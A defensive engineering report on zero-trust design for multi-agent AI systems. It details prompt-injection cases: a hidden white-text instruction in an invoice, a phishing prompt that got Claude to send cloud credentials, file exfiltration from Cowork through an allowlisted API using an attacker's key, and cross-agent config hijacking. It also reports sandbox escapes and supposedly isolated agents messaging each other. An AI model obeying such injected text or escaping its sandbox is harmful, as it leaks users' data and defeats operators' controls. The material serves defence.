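# Zero-trust architecture for multi-agent AI systems

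## Zero trust, prompt injection and the compromised agent

Zero-trust architecture for multi-agent AI systems is a security approach in which no AI agent gets access to data or tools merely because it belongs to the system. A multi-agent system divides a task among several language models, each with its own tools and credentials, and some of these models read web pages, emails or files that an outsider can write. The approach assumes that an attacker can take over any model in the system. The controls that limit the damage therefore sit outside the models, in ordinary software such as sandboxes, credential services and access checks. The approach has two roots that predate language models. One is the zero-trust movement in corporate network security, and the other is the discovery by operating-system designers decades ago that outsiders could trick a program into misusing its legitimate authority.

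### Zero trust in ordinary networks

Organisations used to protect their networks mainly at the edge. A firewall kept outsiders out, and anyone who had logged in on the inside could reach many machines and files. An attacker who got past the firewall could therefore move easily from one machine to the next, which security engineers call lateral movement. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicised the case against trusting a machine because of its location on the network, and John Kindervag of the research firm Forrester later coined the name "zero trust".

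*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-207, is the usual reference. It defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate access decisions, request by request, "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Each decision should grant the least privilege that the task needs, such as permission to read one file but not to delete the folder. A request from inside the company's network has to meet the same requirements as one from a café.

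Two components control access. A policy decision point decides whether a subject may use a resource, and the subject takes no part in that decision. A policy enforcement point sits in the path of the traffic and opens, monitors or closes the connection accordingly. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which checks the request against the organisation's rules, and a policy administrator, which carries out the result, for instance by issuing a credential for the session.

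A checkpoint's location matters as much as what it checks. Rose and colleagues give the example of an airport, where passengers go through security once and then wait in a boarding area where everyone is trusted. The checkpoint can't apply further rules to people who have already passed it, so the boarding area (the "implicit trust zone") should be as small as possible, and the checkpoint should be as close as possible to whatever it protects.

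NIST's text is not quite consistent on how often access decisions must be made. Its definition of zero trust refers to decisions for each request, but one of the seven tenets refers to each session and says trust may have been evaluated only "sometime recently". Another tenet calls for continual re-evaluation during the session. The difference is small for an office worker at a laptop but large for an AI agent, which can be harmless at the start of a session and under an attacker's control two minutes later because of an email it opened.

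NIST's definition of a subject includes programs as well as people, so it already covers agents. But most of the checks verify the subject's identity and the condition of its device, such as whether security patches are installed. An agent hijacked by an attacker's instructions can pass these checks because it still has valid credentials and runs on a healthy machine. NIST also allows policy to consider unusual behaviour, but a hijacked agent may make the same sort of database query on the attacker's behalf that it makes in its normal work.

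### Agents and prompt injection

An agent is a language model and the program that runs it. It chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which may search a mailbox, query a database or run code. In a multi-agent system, one agent, the orchestrator, splits the task, instructs the other agents and combines their results. An agent that receives its task from another agent is a sub-agent.

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. Sometimes a user pastes in the text after getting it from a stranger. More often it arrives indirectly, in untrusted data, which is any content that someone outside the system's trusted parties could have written or altered, such as a web page, a calendar invitation, or a software project's README file.

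The attack works because a language model takes in everything as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words). The program around the model assembles that sequence from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools have returned. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give some parts more weight than others, but the model may not always do so. With a database, a programmer can send a command separately from the values that go into it, and the database will never execute a value as a command. A language model has no such guarantee, because any token in the sequence can influence any output.

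Researchers have tried to build the missing boundary between instructions and data, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested some of their defences. One defence, Spotlighting, uses special delimiters to mark which text the model should heed. Against a standard set of fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, it kept attack success rates as low as 1%. When a search program kept rewriting the attack in response to the defence, the rate rose above 95%. Another defence, StruQ, trains the model to keep instructions and data apart. The attackers could write only in the data portion, yet they succeeded in every case they tried, usually with text that imitated a system-level instruction. Both defences rely on the model to keep to the boundary, and nothing enforces it.

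### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is the classic account of a user exploiting a program's authority. It tells what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on how people used the language to a file in its system directory, so staff had given it a licence to write to files in that directory. The billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the output overwrote the billing records.

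Hardy could not find a faulty line in the compiler. The code that wrote debugging output to whatever file the user named was correct when written, but became wrong when the compiler got its licence. Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from both the user who ran it and the licence, and could not specify which one to use for a particular write. Such a program is called a confused deputy because someone who lacks its legitimate authority can trick it into using that authority.

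The engineers tried to patch the problem by adding a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but they soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy's last written statement of the conditions under which a program could open a file contained fourteen logical operators. He came to favour capabilities instead. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. A user who wants output in a certain file passes the compiler a capability for that file, so a user without a capability for the billing file cannot direct output to it.

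An agent that reads mail and can query a customer database is a deputy in much the same position as Hardy's compiler, because it serves the user but also receives requests from anyone who has the email address. Once Hardy's compiler had a way to specify which authority each write should use, it would specify the correct one. But if an agent is compromised, we must assume that an attacker chooses its output, so it will specify whichever of its authorities suits the attacker. Capabilities still help, but only by limiting which authorities the agent is given.

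### The design standard

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) turns that idea into a test for multi-agent systems. A system passes only if an agent whose model output is entirely controlled by an attacker "still cannot exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it". The paper also requires that a stolen credential be useless outside the workload it belongs to, and that every privileged action leave a trail. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells security products for agents, but the standard can be judged independently of those products. This report applies it to every control discussed from here on.

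Dantuluri and Sundi require a policy enforcement point outside the model to decide whether an action is permissible. If the model's own reasoning made that decision, a hijacked model would permit the action. They regard this requirement as the one that makes the others on their list achievable, and they built and tested a delegation broker based on it.

The standard has two limits. It depends on the enforcement points working correctly, so a bug in one of them voids the guarantee. It also does not prevent a compromised agent from doing harm within its permissions. If an agent is allowed to email anybody, an attacker who hijacks it can do the same, and the system would still meet the standard. The standard does provide a known bound on the blast radius, which is the most harm that can follow from the compromise of one component. The narrower the permissions delegated to that component, the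 tighter the bound.

Most work on prompt injection has instead aimed to make compromise less likely. Developers train models to ignore injected text, put classifiers in front of them, or ask a person to approve each step. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from May 2026, says that the risk of a deployment depends on both how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training has made failures less likely, but each new permission has increased the possible damage. Human approval turned out to be a weak check. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved roughly 93% of the permission prompts they saw.

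In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded a colleague by email to run a ready-made prompt in Claude Code. The prompt read like routine set-up work, but one step told Claude to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not detect the attack, because the instruction had come from the user. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped it, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach.

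### How often injections succeed

Prompt injection still matters because some attempts succeed, though nearly all now fail against the best models. Anthropic reported that, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 had a success rate of about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to what has failed. Figures for an older model come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for newer models come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The tests differ, so only the last three rows are directly comparable.

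| Model | Gray Swan test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | "Very strong" injections | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent Red Teaming | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | IPI benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | IPI benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
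| GPT-5.6 Sol | IPI benchmark | not given | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |

Claude Opus 5.5, the newest model covered here, has no row in the table because Anthropic summarises its result in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, released in September, describes it as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the document, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

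The column for repeated attempts matters most to someone designing a system. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 100, that is 9.5%. The measured 5–6% is somewhat lower, presumably because every variant of the attack fails in some scenarios, but it is still around fifty times the single-attempt figure. Emails cost nothing to send, and if an assistant opens every message, the attacker gets as many attempts as the mail filter lets through.

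Attack success rates also depend heavily on the agent's task. VentureBeat reported that no attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, the success rate was 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. According to VentureBeat's account of the Opus 4.8 system card, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded in coding without safeguards and 2.09% with them. In the browser, the rate without safeguards was about 31%.

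The most striking improvement has also come in browsers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. This is a real advance, and injection is no longer trivially easy against every model. But zero out of 129 is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the scenarios fairly represent what attackers will try, which they may not. *FrontierBreach*, from the security vendor PromptArmor, claims successful attacks on frontier models from every provider in simulated business workflows, and OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

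How far to trust a low attack success rate depends on who did the attacking, and the study by Nasr and colleagues remains the best warning of this. The team, drawn largely from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They attacked each defence with adaptive methods, which proposed an attack, scored the result and tried again: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search guided by a language model, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Of four classifiers that screen text for injections, three let through more than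 90% of attacks and the fourth let through 71%. On a subset of scenarios where the team compared methods, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

Many of the successful injections did not look like attacks. One was worded as a new company policy that required every rescheduled meeting to be logged by deleting a certain file. A classifier that blocked such a sentence would also block a lot of ordinary office mail.

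The study gave its attackers generous computing budgets and, in some tests, the classifier's confidence scores, which a real attacker may lack. Its target models are also older than those in the table. According to the study, training does produce meaningful robustness when the attacks keep evolving alongside the model, but only against the range of attacks the training covers. OpenAI has since done similar training at large scale. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes an attacker model that learns by competing with the models it attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injection attempts. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the same model failed in 20% of cases within 15 attempts. The two tests differ in kind and in the number of tries, but a gap that wide suggests that robustness to one attacker carries over only partly to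 another. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a case in which training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and cautions that a large set of attacks may be the same attack repeated many times.

So a designer can reasonably expect compromise to be rare, and cannot expect it never to happen.

### An office assistant and an invoice

For example, a small company might build an office assistant from four agents. The mail reader opens incoming messages and attachments and reports what they contain. It is the only agent that takes in untrusted data directly. The records agent can query the private customer database, which holds names, addresses and payment histories. The notification agent can send email to any outside address. The orchestrator receives requests from the staff, passes tasks to the other three agents and reads what they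 return. It has no mail or records tools of its own.

An employee asks the assistant to process the new invoices. The orchestrator has the mail reader extract the sender, amount and order number from each one. It then has the records agent check the order against the database and the notification agent write to the sender to confirm receipt. Each agent needs the access it has, and the work is so routine that nobody wants to approve every step by hand.

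One of the invoices the mail reader opens this morning is a PDF attachment from an attacker. To a person it looks ordinary, with a letterhead, a plausible sum and a due date. Below the total, in white type on a white background, the attacker has written that a new verification procedure requires the recipient to confirm its customer records before the invoice can be processed, and that the full list, with payment histories, should go to the address on the invoice. The attacker has no account or password at the company and does not need to know how many agents it has.

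## How sandboxes limit what a compromised agent can touch

Suppose an attacker hides instructions in an invoice and gains control of the output of the agent that reads mail. The damage the attacker can then do depends on which files the agent's program can open, which other programs it can start and which network addresses it can contact. A sandbox is an environment that restricts all three. It applies the same restrictions whether a harmful command comes from an attacker, a careless employee or a mistake by the model, but it doesn't make an injection less likely to succeed.

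A layer below the agent's own program, such as the operating system, has to enforce the sandbox's limits. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, explains that agents often write and run scripts. The agent's program can inspect a command before running it, but it can't see or control what happens once that command starts another program. An attacker can therefore use a permitted command to run a forbidden one. The operating system can apply the same limits to every process in the sandbox, however the process started.

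The kernel is the core of the operating system. A program has to send the kernel a request, called a system call, to open a file, start a process or make a network connection. Isolation methods differ mainly in which kernel handles these calls. The ratings in this table come from Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* and are engineering judgements, not test results. The "host" is the computer that runs the sandbox.

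| Method | Isolation strength | Overhead | What must break for an agent to get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Good | Very low | The host's kernel |
| Container | Depends on the set-up | Low | The host's kernel |
| Container with gVisor | Excellent if set up correctly | Medium to high | gVisor's own kernel and the host's |
| Virtual machine | Excellent if set up correctly | High | The hypervisor or the code that imitates hardware |

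Anthropic uses a different sandboxing method in each of three products, and has published more than most companies about how those methods failed. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, complains that makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust a sandbox.

### Process sandboxes and Claude Code

A process sandbox uses features already in the operating system to limit an ordinary program. Claude Code, which runs on a developer's own computer, uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands in the sandbox can write only inside the project folder, and they have no network access until someone approves a domain. The sandbox barely slows commands down, though some tools, including Docker, don't run inside it.

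The network and filesystem restrictions depend on each other. An agent with free network access could send out any secret it can read, and an agent that can write anywhere could alter a system file so that another program opens a connection for it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the sandbox, reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. That figure does not measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped, but it is relevant to security because people who see fewer prompts may read them more carefully.

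According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read almost the whole computer by default, including cloud credentials and the keys for logging in to other machines, though users can block those folders. If a required package is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. When the sandbox causes a command to fail, Claude may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, leaving the user's approval as the only barrier. Administrators can switch off both fallbacks, and should do so on any machine where an agent reads untrusted data.

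Claude Code's command sandbox covers shell commands, but two kinds of component run directly on the host: hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, and MCP servers, which are programs that make tools available to agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore advises against relying on the command sandbox alone for unattended work. The user can instead run all of Claude Code inside a sandbox, which also confines the hooks and servers.

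Claude Code's sub-agents run in the same process as the agent that started them and share its sandbox configuration. So if a developer has a sub-agent read an untrusted web page to protect the main agent, the sub-agent's commands can still touch every file that the main agent's commands can.

Even with strict settings, a sandboxed process makes its system calls to the same kernel as everything else on the computer. Filters can block some of these calls, but gVisor, an open-source isolation project, describes such a program as "one system call away from host compromise". A flaw in any allowed call may let the program escape. A tight filter also has to be tailored to each program, which is awkward when an agent may write a different one every few minutes.

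### gVisor and claude.ai

A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network on a machine. In an ordinary container, the program's system calls still go to the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let the program escape. gVisor puts a second kernel, called the Sentry, between the program and the host's kernel. The Sentry runs as a normal program on the host and reimplements much of Linux in Go, a language that prevents many common memory errors.

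When a program in the container requests its process ID, for example, the Sentry looks it up in its own table, and the host's kernel never receives the request. When a request does need the host, the Sentry makes its own calls from a short permitted list and never passes the program's call straight through. To escape, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code.

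How much the sandbox slows a program depends on what the program does. According to Anthropic, pure computation runs at about full speed, simple system calls take about twice as long, and programs that constantly open and close files, as a large software build can, run 10 to 200 times slower. Programs also can't use any Linux feature that the Sentry lacks.

In claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, Claude runs the code it writes in a gVisor container. The container runs on Anthropic's servers, has no access to the user's computer and loses its files when the session ends. This isolation means a compromised agent can do very little damage, but it also keeps Claude from doing much useful work on a user's files. The design mainly protects Anthropic's infrastructure and keeps customers apart from one another.

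gVisor has limits that its developers state plainly. In gVisor's *Security Model* they warn that it generally does not stop hardware side channels, in which one program infers another's data from the behaviour of the processor. They add that a sandbox is "not a substitute for a secure architecture", since an attacker has no need to break the kernel if a vulnerable service on the host will accept a connection.

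### Virtual machines and Cowork

A virtual machine runs a complete operating system with its own kernel, called the guest kernel. A hypervisor on the host divides the real hardware among virtual machines, with help from the processor. Code that takes over the guest kernel is still inside the virtual machine, and to get out it must exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or in the software that imitates disks and network cards. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* notes that attackers have escaped ordinary containers in practice through kernel flaws, but to escape a virtual machine they must first break hardware-enforced virtualisation.

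A full virtual machine takes memory and time to start. Firecracker, a stripped-down design, can start a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory, so the overhead can be low even for a system that launches many agents. gVisor's developers dispute the common assumption that virtual machines are always safer. They argue that the code that imitates hardware can be more complex than a system call, and that flaws in it are just as serious.

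Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. Anthropic reasoned that most office workers, unlike developers, can't judge a shell command before approving it, so Cowork needed a boundary that didn't depend on the user's judgment. The machine contains only the folder the user selects and Claude's own settings folder. Credentials stay in the host's keychain.

In the first version of Cowork, the agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine. The loop is the program that sends the conversation to the model, receives the reply and starts the tools. No process outside the virtual machine could grant an exception to the sandbox, whereas Claude Code has one that decides for each command whether to apply it. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude couldn't help fix the problem, so Anthropic moved the loop to the host and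 left code execution inside the virtual machine.

Anthropic describes the security effect of moving the agent loop to the user's computer as minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network connections the agent's code can access. That seems right for the code, but the loop itself now runs outside the virtual machine and processes output an attacker may have influenced, so a bug in it could expose files there. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the user's computer, partly because some of them need to communicate with other programs on it. Administrators decide which servers to allow, as they would for any installed software.

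In May 2026, Anthropic reported that its hypervisors and gVisor had been dependable and that its own custom code had been the weak point. Two months later, *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that researchers had got Cowork out of its sandbox and into files on a Mac, and that Anthropic had only partially mitigated the problem. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* describes an agent escaping a virtual machine through a previously unknown flaw in Linux. The two articles may describe the same escape. Designers should treat a virtual machine as a strong barrier that can fail.

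Companies tend to discover late that isolation also limits their own security monitoring. Many of them install software that checks each computer for signs of intrusion, but it can't monitor what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators fetch event logs afterwards, though it concedes that these don't replace live monitoring.

### File access

A sandboxed agent usually needs some of the user's files, so the operator mounts a folder to make it appear inside the sandbox. Cowork has three mount modes: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. The mail reader in the invoice example needs only read access to the attachments. The mode without deletion might suit a records folder, although an agent could still ruin a file's contents by overwriting them.

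A mounted folder can expose files outside it through symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. The software has to follow a link before checking whether the resulting path is allowed. If it checks first, it approves the link inside the folder and then gives the agent the file outside it. Read-only folders can also leak secrets, because software projects often contain files with passwords or API keys. Anthropic suggests copying only the necessary files into the sandbox.

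If an agent has to change files, an overlay file system can store the changes in a separate layer and leave the originals alone. A person or program can then inspect the changes and apply or discard them. This review adds work to every task, and the overlay protects the originals only if the reviewer actually inspects the changes before applying them.

### Egress control

Egress control limits what may leave the sandbox and where it may go, and it is enforced outside the agent. In the strictest common arrangement, the sandbox has no network connection of its own, so direct connections from programs inside it fail. Programs can reach the network only through a proxy on the host, which checks each destination against a list of approved domains (an allowlist) and logs the request.

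NVIDIA also recommends restricting DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses. An attacker who runs the name server for a domain can receive data in the names that a program looks up, even if the program never connects to that domain. These controls are inconvenient because an agent that needs a new software package may have to wait until someone approves the site that hosts it. If users can approve sites themselves, the allowlist may grow until it blocks very little.

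The protection an egress rule provides depends on how much of each request the proxy can read. Most traffic is encrypted, and the standard proxy in Claude Code checks only the hostname the program supplies. A program can exploit this through domain fronting, in which it gives the proxy an approved hostname but sends the encrypted request to a different site on the same hosting service. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can catch this, but the operator must install and manage extra certificates.

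The filter itself may also be faulty. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported in October that the security start-up AIR had found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product, that let an agent exploit certificate checks to send data past the allowlist. Docker patched a different flaw a month later. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that this flaw could disclose API keys to unapproved destinations without any agent leaving its virtual machine.

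Some traffic may bypass the filter by design. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* notes that Cowork's web search and web fetch tools are not subject to its egress controls. Anthropic documents this, but an administrator who sets a tight allowlist could easily assume that it covers these tools.

### How files left Cowork through an approved domain

An agent's allowlist almost always needs at least one entry, because the agent has to contact its model. Cowork's list included Anthropic's API address for this reason. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a preview, PromptArmor showed how an attacker could use that entry to steal files.

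In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the victim connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents, then uploads a document found online that is presented as a guide for Claude on analysing such files. It contains instructions in white one-point type, along with an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. When the victim asks for an analysis, Claude follows the hidden instructions and uses the attacker's key to upload the largest file it can find to Anthropic's file-storage service, where it appears in the attacker's account. The victim never sees a request for approval.

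PromptArmor demonstrated this on Claude Haiku, a smaller model. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5, which was harder to manipulate, also leaked customer records through the same service in a different scenario. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had found the flaw in claude.ai before Cowork existed. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic acknowledged his report but did not fix the flaw.

The virtual machine worked as designed. The proxy let the request through because Anthropic's address was on the allowlist. Hiding the user's credentials from the agent would not have helped, because the attacker had supplied a credential in the document. Unlike the compiler in Hardy's story, which misused authority it already had, the agent delivered the files using authority the attacker gave it.

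Anthropic concluded that approving a domain on an allowlist also approves every function the agent can call there. It had allowed its own address so that Cowork could send text to a model, but the same entry let Cowork upload files to any customer's account. Similarly, if a company approves github.com so that an agent can download code, an attacker might have the agent upload the company's code to the attacker's own repository. Cowork failed the standard that Dantuluri and Sundi proposed, since nobody had explicitly delegated the power to send files to strangers.

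Anthropic added a proxy that intercepts requests to its API. Each virtual machine receives a token for its session, and the proxy passes only requests that carry that token. The proxy now blocks requests that use an attacker's key, even though their destination is on the allowlist. It also blocks certain headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data on the agent's behalf.

The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine because a request's origin is clear only there. On Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks like a request from any other customer. However, the proxy presumably would not survive an attacker who gained full control of the guest, whereas Anthropic explains that two of the machine's six main isolation mechanisms would, since they sit outside the guest kernel.

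The repair was also easier for Anthropic than it would be for most companies, because Anthropic controls the API, the token and the virtual machine. To do the same for someone else's service, a company generally has to decrypt the traffic and write rules for that service. Claude Code's cloud version does this for git, the standard tool for sharing code, with a proxy that checks, among other things, that the agent is pushing to the branch configured for the session. Writing such a rule takes more effort than adding a domain name to a list, but it gives the agent much less access.

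### Agents that share a workspace

A multi-agent system also has to protect its agents from each other. If two of them can write to the same folder, a compromise of one can spread to the other without either leaving its sandbox.

In *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, a September 2025 post on his blog Embrace The Red, Rehberger demonstrated that a hijacked coding agent can compromise another by editing its configuration. In his example, a developer uses GitHub Copilot and Claude Code on the same project. A prompt injection hijacks Copilot and makes it add a malicious MCP server to Claude Code's configuration file. The entry for a local MCP server includes the command that starts it, so when the developer next opens Claude Code, it reads the altered file and runs the attacker's command. Claude Code can then rewrite Copilot's configuration.

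Vendors had by then begun to stop agents from changing their own settings, after Rehberger showed that an injected agent could switch off its own approval prompts. Willison (2025) observed that this protection fails when several agents work on one system, because each guards its own files but may leave the others' open. Microsoft did not consider the demonstration severe enough for an immediate fix. Six months later, Kaplan (2026) independently arrived at the same technique in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* and found that it still worked even as agents got better at protecting themselves. Neither researcher claimed to have seen criminals use it. The attack also requires a developer to open the second agent after the first has changed its files, which is routine for people who use two agents on one project.

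Configuration files are dangerous because a program may execute what they contain. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code acting on material in a project folder before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the simplest case, an attacker put a hook in a project's settings file. When a developer downloaded the project to review it and started Claude Code, the hook ran the attacker's command before the trust question appeared. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to read such files only after the user has answered.

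NVIDIA's guidance addresses this directly. It has three mandatory controls:

- Block network access except to known, approved destinations.
- Block writes to files outside the workspace.
- Block writes to configuration files wherever they are, including inside the workspace.

Users may approve some exceptions to the first two rules but none to the last, so a person has to make any configuration changes by hand. NVIDIA's guidance also recommends blocking reads outside the workspace, giving the sandbox its own kernel, and clearing the sandbox regularly so that secrets and code don't accumulate. Users should approve each action that would break isolation separately, because an attacker can reuse a standing approval. The recommendations draw on the experience of NVIDIA's red team, but NVIDIA gives no figures for how many attacks each control stops.

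Blocking writes to configuration files is difficult because someone has to identify which files count. Anthropic's sandbox for the whole of Claude Code denies writes to a set of risky files by default, but on Linux it compiles the list only at launch, so the list doesn't cover configuration files in projects the agent downloads later in the session. Users also have to add some of Claude Code's own configuration paths.

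Other programs on the host may trust ordinary files that the agent writes. In July 2026, Pillar Security published a series of escapes from coding agents' sandboxes. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) traces the problem to components outside the sandbox that read the agent's output. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) describes how an agent writes a file where it has permission to write, and a trusted program later runs it. A stronger kernel boundary wouldn't help. The operator has to sandbox the trusted program as well, or check the file before it leaves the agent's workspace.

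Separate workspaces are the simplest protection between agents. Each agent gets a folder that no other agent can write to, and trusted software copies across only what the next step needs. The separation must extend beyond files. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an August report for METR, which evaluates AI models, described how roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. This shows that agents can also communicate through services they share.

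### Misuse of permitted actions

A sandbox can't stop a compromised agent from misusing an action it is allowed to take. NVIDIA excludes manipulated output from its guidance and treats it as the user's responsibility. Such misuse is also hard to find afterwards because, as Anthropic notes, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

The company with the invoices could run each of its four agents in a separate virtual machine, give the mail reader access to only the morning's attachments, and block every network address that the agents don't need. The mail reader's code then couldn't open the customer database or contact the attacker. But the mail reader still has to report to the orchestrator, and its report can state that the sender requires a full customer list before the invoice can go through. If the orchestrator acts on this, the records agent retrieves the list and the notification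 agent emails it to the attacker, both using permissions they already have and without any agent leaving its sandbox.

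## How secret brokers let agents use credentials they never hold

The records agent in the invoice example needs a password to query the customer database, and the notification agent needs a key to send email through the company's mail service. Developers usually put such secrets where the agent runs, in a configuration file, the agent's prompt, or an environment variable (a named value that a program inherits from whatever started it). Most are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds them. An agent that can read one can leak it, and an attacker can then use it from another computer long after the agent's session has ended.

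Agents can leak credentials even without an attacker. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, describes a developer who asks an agent to connect a program to an outside service. The agent opens the project's `.env` file to find the key's name, and the key itself enters the model's context. From there it can end up in a test file or published code. Docker cites figures from the security firm GitGuardian showing that AI-assisted code leaks secrets at about twice the rate for GitHub as a whole, though people who use agents may write different kinds of programs. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. A skill's text enters the model's context and its scripts inherit the user's stored credentials, so together they can expose a key that neither would expose alone.

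Exposed keys are common. An audit of a fleet of healthcare agents, reported in *Caging the Agents* (2026), found them in shell start-up scripts and in configuration files that every user of the machine could read. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of the AI-agent social network Moltbook, found 572 strings that matched the pattern of an API key in posts and comments by 101 agents, though a match doesn't prove that a key works. An analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, cited by Ganesan (2026) in *Agent Authenticator*, found that 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for issuing tokens with limited permissions.

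An attacker may only need to ask an agent for a key, which worked in nearly every run of Anthropic's phishing exercise. The prompt told Claude to read the file where Amazon's command-line tools keep their keys, encode the contents and send them. The encoding could defeat a filter that looks for strings shaped like keys. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. The researchers later shared the prompt on the company's internal Slack, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's own agents read Slack. The researchers then added a marker string to show whether any agent had picked up the prompt.

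If the file had contained only a placeholder, Claude would have sent the attacker a worthless string.

### One request through a broker

A secret broker is a trusted service that holds credentials and makes authenticated requests for agents that never see them. It has to run outside the sandbox. Suppose the notification agent wants to confirm receipt of an invoice through the mail service's web interface:

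1. The agent names a connector, which is the broker's record of a service, its address and its credential. With some brokers it instead sends an ordinary web request with a placeholder where the key belongs.
2. The broker authenticates the workload, which here means the program making the request. It may check a token issued for that session, or ask the operating system which process opened the connection. It doesn't rely on the name the agent gives.
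3. The broker checks the destination, the method (reading and sending use different ones) and the arguments against its rules. If any of them fails, the broker refuses the request without using the credential.
4. The broker inserts the credential, verifies the identity of the mail service's server and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.
5. The broker searches the reply for copies of the credential, removes any it finds, logs the transaction and passes the reply to the agent.

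Many brokers do only part of this, and the checks in the third step vary most. Designs also differ in what they give the agent.

| Design | What the agent gets | What a compromised agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Credential-injecting proxy | A placeholder or a connector's name | Send any request that the proxy allows to that service |
| Narrow-operation broker | A handle for one kind of action | Repeat that action with any arguments that pass the checks |
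| Hardware-bound key | The use of a key it can't copy | Take any action that its signed permissions allow |

### Credential-injecting proxies

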